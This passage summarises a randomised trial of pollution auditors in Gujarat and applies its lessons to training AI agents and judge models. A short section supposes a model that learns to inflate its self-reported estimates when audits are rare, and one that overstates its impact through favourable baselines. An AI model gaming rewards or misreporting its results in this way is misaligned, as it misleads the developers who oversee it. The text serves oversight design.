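Outside auditors checked factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

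- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 73% of factories as just below the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. The package cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest firms.

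The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the worst polluters, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

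Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also warn that two years may be too short to see whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

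The trial is strong evidence that an outside estimator isn't independent if the agent can choose, pay or dismiss it. It is weaker evidence about baselines, because the auditors measured pollution that was actually there, and a second visit could show that a reading was wrong. The baseline for a forest project is how much forest would have disappeared without it, which nobody can check by visiting.

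### From organisations to trained models

A person can change their behaviour after reading a new contract, but a model in training changes only in response to the rewards it receives. By the audit condition, checking one report in a thousand with a penalty of 1,000 should deter an agent whose honest work earns a reward of 0.2. But a training run of 500 reports has a 61% chance of containing no audit, and in those runs the model would learn that inflating its estimate always raises its reward. A designer who relies on training should therefore use frequent checks with moderate penalties, even where rare checks with severe penalties would deter a person equally well.

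The Gujarat reforms also relied on human auditors wanting future work and being able to lose their licences, which may not be true of a judge model. A bonus for accuracy has no effect on a frozen judge, so the developer would have to use the repeat measurements to train it. Random assignment makes human auditors harder to bribe, but it doesn't help if all the judges are copies of one model with the same errors.

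The experience with forest baselines probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Training can favour comparisons that overstate an agent's impact if they earn more reward than accurate ones, just as a market favours developers who choose such comparisons if they make more money by doing so.

Developers have an advantage over people who evaluate charities or forests because they can often repeat a task. They can start a software project many times from the same files, with and without the agent, and measure the baseline directly. When an agent works among patients or forests, the developer can't repeat the task from the same starting point and needs a control group.
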